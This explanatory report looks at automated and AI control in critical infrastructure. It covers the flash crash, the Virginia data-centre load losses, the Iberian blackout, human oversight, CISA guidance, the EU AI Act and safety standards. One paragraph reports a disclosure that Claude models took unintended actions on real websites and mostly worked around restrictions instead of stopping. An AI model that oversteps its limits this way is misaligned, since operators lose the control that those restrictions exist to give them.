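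Shares fared worse than futures. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading if prices moved too fast. This precaution was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers at once. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, but other exchanges did not, and sellers' orders went there instead. CME Group records a trade in the consulting company Accenture at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the pause in futures. Such prices were possible because some traders kept placeholder bids of one cent that they never expected anyone to accept.

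Delayed data added to the confusion. ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) says that for more than five minutes, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were late by 5 to 20 seconds or more. A delay that long would hardly matter when heating a building, but futures had just fallen 1.2% in half a second.

The same program with a price limit could have been a better controller. The CFTC and SEC found that the investor had made a similar sale within the previous year, using manual trading and programs that took account of price. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. A human trader might therefore have prevented the crash by selling more slowly, but not by reacting in the last half-second.

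The pause in futures probably helped because it was automatic. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports this claim. The pause also covered the only exchange where E-minis traded, so sellers could not move to another one the way they could with shares.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Fixed protection logic disconnected the data centres in northern Virginia from the grid on 10 July 2024, so a learned controller was not the cause there either, although some of the data centres may have been running AI models.

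NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a lightning arrester that failed on a 230 kV line at about 7 p.m. and caused a permanent fault. Most line faults are brief, so the line's automatic controls tried three times from each end to reconnect it. The original fault and these attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the line's own protection worked correctly each time.

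Data centres have batteries and generators for such dips. Many also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until somebody reconnects them manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above nominal. Neither rise was dangerous, but operators switched off capacitors to bring the voltage down.

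The line's controls and the data centres' counters each worked as designed, but together they turned one broken component into a large loss of demand. Because many sites used the same kind of rule, they disconnected from the grid at the same time. Sixteen seconds was too short for a person to notice the pattern and intervene.

Small changes in settings could have prevented most of the loss. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a data centre set to disconnect at the fifth would have stayed connected. If a third of the 1,260 MW had been set to disconnect at the third dip, a third at the fourth and the rest at the fifth, the grid would have lost 420 MW at the third dip and another 420 MW about five seconds later, and kept the rest. However, higher thresholds expose a site's equipment to more dips. The other option is to space out the attempts to reconnect the line, and NERC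 advises grid operators to consider sensitive loads when they set up these sequences.

The problem has since grown. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025, though Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes a NERC engineer who put it at 1,800 MW. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power on 22 July 2026, the most PJM had ever seen.

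According to preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy, the July 2026 event began when a conductor pulled out of its fitting, apparently because somebody had tightened the bolts incorrectly and the fitting overheated. Consumers using about 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid at 07:56:33, and others using 1,099 MW disconnected at 07:57:40. Wharton attributes the second loss to high voltage caused by the first. If so, this was the same kind of loop as in Spain, except that consumers disconnected instead of generators, and the second step was only 37% as large as the first, so the process died out. But the last attempts to reconnect the line came 15 and 10 seconds before the second loss, and the voltage dips they caused may explain part of it.

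PJM brought its power balance back within limits in nine minutes, and the customers returned within half an hour. Even a capable AI in the control room would not have prevented the transfers, because they started inside the data centres and were over before it could have acted. It might have been more useful months earlier, to search for settings that many sites shared.

NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted such losses. It issued an alert in September 2025 and a more serious one on 4 May 2026. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes the May alert as only the third of its level in NERC's 58-year history. In its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC says it acted because large drops and oscillations in demand happen within seconds and leave little or no room to respond in real time.

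### Incidents that involve AI

The blackout, the flash crash and the data-centre losses did not test a learned controller. A count of AI incidents in infrastructure would not yet be a good substitute for such a test, because many errors never become incidents. On Interstate 24 in Nashville, software removed unlawful speed limits before the signs could show them. In the Darmstadt factory, the learned controller let tank temperatures fall further below target than the old rules did, but low tank temperatures in a research factory do not lead to an official inquiry.

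The public may also not find out that a controller used machine learning. It still does not know which plant was behind the first oscillation in Spain or what software the plant ran. A search of incident records for "AI" would miss a case like this even if the software had contained a neural network.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping, though Anthropic called the impact minimal. In a control room, an agent that behaves this way would need the kind of independent guard described earlier.

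### Failure rates and failures that never happened

Case reports describe failures in detail but do not show how often they occur. UKERC quotes an estimate of one or two major power outages a year worldwide, but this does not separate outages under automatic control from those under manual control. Suppose automatic controllers cause nine of ten reported failures but also make 99% of the decisions. They then fail about one-eleventh as often per decision as people do, though someone who read only the ten reports would probably conclude that they fail more often.

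Reports also rarely cover what automation prevented. Protection disconnected the lines between Spain and France at 12:33:21, which kept the collapse from spreading into the rest of Europe. This success is on record only because the other defences failed. Governors and relays handle smaller disturbances all the time, but these don't lead to expert investigations because the power stays on.

Near misses can also fall below the threshold for reporting. According to a chapter of the panel's report, reposted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. This was not a voltage violation because the European classification counts only periods of more than 30 seconds. The oscillations before the blackout did not meet any of the criteria either. If the grid had recovered at 12:33, the official statistics would have shown little sign of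 how close it came to collapse.

WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the investigating panel as saying that it could not establish why some generators had disconnected because their owners had no fault recordings. Many clocks also disagreed enough to make the exact order of events uncertain. Anyone who puts a learned controller into service could avoid these problems by recording its inputs and commands with synchronised clocks, but they would also have to record data from the equipment around it.

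The parties to an accident also emphasise different causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that some generators had disconnected incorrectly and that others had broken the voltage-control rules. EPRI's review, conducted for Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish power companies, gives more attention to the operator's switching and planning. Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against the grid operator and the big generating companies, and Bialek reports that the results were still unknown in August.

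Important causes can also emerge years later. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with using deceptive orders to manipulate the E-mini market, including on the day of the flash crash. The regulators' 2010 report had not identified him.

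## Operator surveys, official guidance and law

Operators and regulators have to approve or refuse proposals for AI controllers now, before accident investigations can show how well the controllers work. Their judgements show which uses of AI the people responsible for the equipment will accept, and on what conditions, but are weaker evidence about performance than experiments.

### What operators report and do

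On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's gas, water and electric utilities to report on their use of AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the inquiry as an audit. According to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026), utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November. National Grid, one of the state's largest utilities, said it would provide an inventory of its AI use.

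Most of the uses that prompted the order do not involve direct control. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools also bring risks. The regulators' concerns included privacy and AI models' tendency to make things up.

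An inventory could show how common each use is, unlike CISA's list of examples. But the type of model is a poor guide to the risk. A classical model that operates a valve matters more to the water supply than a generative model that drafts letters. The most useful entries would be what each model's output connects to, what takes over if the model fails, and how often that happens. Some utilities may not have all this information. CISA notes that vendors now build AI into their devices, including models that predict grid frequency.

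Industry discussions are weaker evidence of what operators think. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the cybersecurity community. Even a random sample of 70 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and roundtable attendees are not a random sample of control-room staff. Such meetings can reveal concerns but not how widespread they are.

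How operators acted in the trials and deployments described earlier may be more informative. The traffic centre in Nashville gave up some possible performance so that it could explain its speed limits to motorists, and the companies running the cooling trials kept the ability to take back control from the AI. In both cases, operators seem to have cared more about being able to understand and override the software than about whether it used machine learning.

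### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies in the US and allied countries is voluntary. BP, Australian infrastructure organisations and several security companies contributed to it. It advises owners to check first whether an established technology meets their needs.

In a fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It first sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. This makes it harder to declare a disappointing project a success. However, the example doesn't compare the AI with a better maintenance schedule, which might meet the same targets.

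For AI that acts on equipment, CISA's main recommendations are as follows.

- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.
- Make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Set thresholds in advance for leaving AI control, for example when its outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety.
- Test the AI away from the working plant first, including with real hardware.
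- Record the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.

CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", citing their tendency to fabricate information.

CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the plant to a separate AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. If owners applied this recommendation strictly, it would exclude feedback control, because a controller's commands have to reach the equipment. A forecaster or an adviser could still work this way. The NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, recommends this arrangement only "where appropriate" in its summary of the guidance, which leaves room for exceptions.

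CISA's guidance gives no numerical thresholds for switching from AI control to a fallback, which is reasonable because it covers everything from dams to traffic lights. Engineers have to calculate the thresholds for each plant. On the island grid described earlier, a slower monitor had to switch to the fallback sooner, so an owner who copied a threshold from a plant with a faster monitor could switch too late.

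### Human approval in fast loops

"Human in the loop" can mean that a person approves each action, or only watches and can intervene. CISA recommends involving operators in critical decisions and adding points where they can intervene, but does not say a person must approve every command. The table shows what approving every command would involve for one person on an eight-hour shift.

| Loop | Commands per shift | Time for each |
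|---|---|---|
| Interstate 24 speed limits | 64,320 | 0.45 seconds |
| Automatic generation control, every 4 seconds | 7,200 | 4 seconds |
| Darmstadt heating network | 160 | 3 minutes |
| Cooling plants in the Trane trials | 96 | 5 minutes |

Nobody could do the first two jobs. A person could do the last two, but someone who approves a hundred sensible commands a day may stop reading them. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer at the cooling plants would see one about every 100 shifts.

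Approval also adds delay to the loop. If a person took two minutes to approve each command in the water-tank example, a gain of 0.8 would make the loop unstable, just as a two-minute measurement delay did. The tank could overflow even if every command the reviewer approved looked correct. CISA gives latency as one reason to limit AI control without a human in the loop, but adding a person to a fast loop makes the latency worse.

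The advice works better if people review what changes slowly. They can choose the limits, the fallback and the goal, approve each software release, and decide when the AI may operate. In Nashville, for example, the team had made 16 software releases by December 2024, few enough for people to examine properly.

In an emergency, human supervision is of little use without a fast automatic fallback. In Spain, an operator who noticed the cascade ten seconds after it began would have had 12 seconds left to diagnose it and act. CISA warns that problems with active AI systems can escalate before operators notice them.

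False alarms use up operators' attention too. CISA advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A program that checks a pump once a minute and is wrong in 0.5% of checks raises about seven false alarms a day. If the pump fails once a month, operators will see around 216 false alarms for each real failure and will probably learn to ignore the alarms.

### Operators' skills

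Manual fallback depends on people who can still run the plant. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", where she argued that operators have to take over in the hardest situations even though automation has left them little practice.

More reliable AI can make the problem worse by giving operators less practice at taking over. If a control room has five crews and its AI fails and hands back control once a month, each crew takes over about once every five months. If the AI improves and fails only once a year, each crew takes over about once every five years, and some operators may never have handled a real failure.

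In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small and pilots are not grid operators, but diagnosis is also the skill control-room operators need most when their automation fails.

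CISA recommends training operators to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. Regular practice at running without the AI would be a natural addition to this training. A cooling plant that saves 9% with AI and runs without it one day in 30 would still save 8.7%. That day would also test the fallback and provide fresh data for comparison. But if conventional rules run the plant that day, staff don't practice their manual skills. To maintain those skills, they have to operate the plant themselves or, where mistakes would be too dangerous, use a simulator.

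### The Carnegie report

In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle to contain. They expect the stakes to be higher this time because a failed AI control system could cut off power or water.

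They also point out that AI systems themselves depend on electricity, water and telecommunications. Infrastructure that relies on AI may therefore lose its controller when it most needs one. For example, an AI in a distant data centre might be unavailable after a blackout, when operators are trying to restart the grid. This is a strong argument for a local fallback that needs neither the AI nor an internet connection.

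As a remedy, they propose introducing AI into critical systems using the practices already established for other advanced technology. They address their recommendations to the federal and state governments, companies and other organisations, and say the measures have to start now, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene as AI displaces workers.

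The argument for acting early seems sound even if the pace of adoption is uncertain. Requiring an independent fallback before installing a controller costs little, but adding one after the manual controls and their operators are gone costs much more. The evidence that AI is already essential to running the grid is weaker. Most uses that regulators describe are inspection, forecasting and advice, and public records of direct control are scarce. If the New York reports show the same pattern, there may be more time to act than the comparison with the internet suggests.

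*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues for limited autonomy because AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures that its training didn't cover. The Iberian collapse shows how unusual such events can be, although people handle them badly too. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) says that AI adoption is outpacing security monitoring and that state-backed attackers are already mapping physical control loops. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so the claim about adoption would be more convincing with independent data.

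### The case for wider use

One argument for moving faster is that existing controllers have faults. At the time of the blackout, Spain's wind and solar plants still followed old voltage rules because regulators had not yet approved better ones. The replacement would have been conventional, not AI, but the delay shows that keeping a familiar controller can be dangerous. A regulator who examines only the risks of the replacement will miss this.

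Grids are also becoming harder to run by hand. On the morning of the blackout, each switching action by Spanish operators changed the conditions for the next. As wind farms, batteries and large data centres multiply, operators will have more combinations to check in the same time. This most directly supports using AI for advice and forecasting. It supports direct control only if the AI outperforms conventional automation, which can also act quickly.

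Consultants and security companies make broader claims. Deloitte says that predictive maintenance, early warning systems and digital twins can lower costs and speed up recovery. Deloitte sells advice on such projects, and none of these examples requires an AI to control equipment. The OT Cyber Coalition argues that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses faster than traditional defences can respond, and wants AI-enabled defences in operational technology. That is a good reason to use AI for detection, but an AI authorised to disconnect equipment would also be a controller and would need the same limits and fallback as any other.

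The argument is easiest to quantify for energy savings. If a cooling plant spends $1 million a year on electricity and AI would save 9%, as at one of the Trane sites, each year of delay costs $90,000. If the worst likely failure would cost $1 million, delay is worthwhile only if the AI adds more than a 9% chance of that failure each year. By the rule of three, about 33 plant-years without such a failure would rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. Thirty-three similar plants could provide that evidence in one year if their failures were independent.

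If an AI would save a grid $1 million a year but could cause a blackout costing $1 billion, the acceptable added risk of a blackout is 0.1% a year. Ruling out a higher risk would take about 3,000 years of operation, which no trial can provide, so the grid operator would have to rely on proofs, guards and a tested fallback. The calculation supports faster adoption in cooling plants and much more caution where one failure could affect a whole region.

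### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed binding law on the subject. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

Those requirements do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, the category that includes critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, the date is 2 August 2028. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include a state agency that runs motorway signs. The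 requirements were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

The definition of a safety component will determine which controllers the Act covers. Under the original text, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. But an explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A neural network that regulated grid frequency would fit the definition but not this description, because a grid can't function without frequency control. The definition has more legal force than the explanatory passage, so such a controller would probably count as high-risk.

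The 2026 amendment narrows the high-risk category. Cooley says that AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically be high-risk if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A program that saves energy in an office cooling system would probably be exempt. A similar program at a hospital might not be, unless an independent controller kept the operating theatres within limits whatever the AI did.

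Many European plants also contain AI-enabled machinery. The amendment moves most of the requirements for this machinery from the AI Act to the EU's machinery rules, and the European Commission has to add suitable health and safety requirements there.

The Act mentions feedback loops, but in a narrower sense than control engineers use. If a high-risk system keeps learning in service, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. One example is a lender that never reconsiders people it has rejected. The provision would also apply to a voltage controller that learned from data distorted by its own earlier mistakes. It would not apply to a controller that no longer learned, even if it made the grid oscillate. That case would have to fall under the Act's general robustness requirement, which specifies no stability margin.

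For human oversight, the Act requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. This is easier to apply to fast loops than a rule that people approve every action. For a grid controller, stopping in a safe state must mean switching to another controller, because turning it off would leave frequency uncontrolled. The Act also requires developers to take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

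Two provisions limit how much evidence the law will produce. For critical infrastructure, developers generally assess their own compliance. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but a disruption to infrastructure counts as one only if it is both serious and irreversible. A blackout that ends after 16 hours might not qualify unless it also harmed people, property or the environment.

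An exemption also applies to products already on sale. Cooley says that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to leave old controllers unchanged. It is less clear whether the exemption would still cover a controller that keeps learning, because its behaviour can change a great deal while its design stays the same.

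### US grid-reliability rules

The United States has no equivalent law on AI in infrastructure, but NERC's reliability standards become binding once federal regulators approve them. These standards mostly specify the results grid companies must achieve, whatever software the companies use. A company that let an AI balance supply and demand would have to meet the same limits and could face the same fines.

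Some standards assume that people are in charge. NERC-certified operators must staff the control-room positions that perform real-time reliability tasks, so a company can't replace these operators with an AI agent, however well the agent performs. The operators don't have to approve every automatic action, and they have never approved the individual commands of automatic generation control.

Other standards would make some learned controllers hard to introduce. NERC has special rules for remedial action schemes, which detect conditions that engineers have specified in advance and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting generators or customers. The regional reliability coordinator must review each scheme before it enters service. A neural network with frozen weights and a fixed trigger could in principle go through this review, but it is hard to see how a controller that chose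 its own triggers, or changed them every night, could.

NERC's cybersecurity standards also require companies to authorise and document software changes at important control centres. These rules suit controllers that engineers update a few times a year, but the AI in the Trane trials retrained every day. It is uncertain whether new network weights alone would count as a software change. If they did, a similar system on the grid would need daily approval; otherwise, its behaviour could change without any of the checks that a minor software update receives.

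### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety deals with equipment designed to prevent harm, such as a system that shuts down an overheating boiler. The main international standard, IEC 61508, grades the functions this equipment performs by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. For functions that operate continuously, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The last column of the table applies the rule of three.

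| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Since nobody can test for that long, the standard relies heavily on how developers design and check their software. Engineers can trace each safety requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, but they can't do this with a neural network because its behaviour is spread over thousands of weights.

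In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a table of software methods advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation at level 1. It treats dynamic reconfiguration, where software rearranges itself while running, the same way. This is narrower than the ban on AI above level 1 that people sometimes attribute to the standard. A developer who uses either method despite the advice has to justify it to the safety assessor. The table was not written for neural controllers, but its entry on reconfiguration fits the AI agents at level 4 of Eslami and Yu's scheme, because those agents can reconnect a controller's parts.

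ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with modern AI more directly. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify other methods to cover what the standards don't. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. A small, frozen network with a verified region of attraction might fit Class II, while a language-model agent seems to belong in Class III for now. The report also distinguishes between AI that carries out the safety function itself, AI that affects that function only indirectly, and AI that is separated from the function so that it can't affect it.

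The report describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn them into requirements that assessors can apply. Operators have good reason to want these requirements, since CISA notes that current AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment.

These standards are strict, but they leave room for AI because they separate ordinary control from protection. Under IEC 61508, a plant's ordinary controller doesn't need a safety integrity level if separate equipment provides the protection and the safety analysis assumes that the controller may fail dangerously as often as once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Under these conditions, an AI could run a boiler, with a conventional device to shut the boiler down if it overheated. The owner would still have to show that the AI couldn't disable the device, distort its sensor readings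 or cause failures more often than the analysis assumed.

### Disagreements about evidence and about values

Although their documents serve different purposes, the agencies, lawmakers and standards bodies all accept some use of AI in infrastructure, hold people responsible for the result, and favour some backup or protection that does not depend on the AI. None treats the AI's average performance as proof that it is safe.

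Some of their differences are factual, and better evidence could settle them. CISA trusts human review more than seems justified when control loops run fast. Owners could test human review by planting faulty proposals among an AI adviser's normal ones and counting how many the operators catch. If the operators caught all 60 out of 60 planted faults, the true miss rate would probably be below 5%. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when. Reports like New York's could show whether Pendleton and colleagues are right about how much infrastructure already depends on AI.

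Evidence can't settle who should bear the risk. The owner of a cooling plant receives the savings from AI control and bears most of the losses when it fails. A grid company might keep part of the savings while its customers bear the losses from a blackout, so it may accept a risk that they would refuse. Regulators could reduce this conflict by making the company liable for more of the damage, but they would still have to decide how much extra risk to hospitals and homes is acceptable in exchange for lower electricity bills.

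People may also want a human to make certain decisions even if software would make better ones. When a grid is short of power, someone has to decide which neighbourhoods lose it first. An AI might find the choice that disconnects the fewest people, but residents could reasonably object if it always disconnected the same district. Officials can debate these priorities in public months before an emergency and publish the order of disconnection, which automatic equipment can then follow within seconds.
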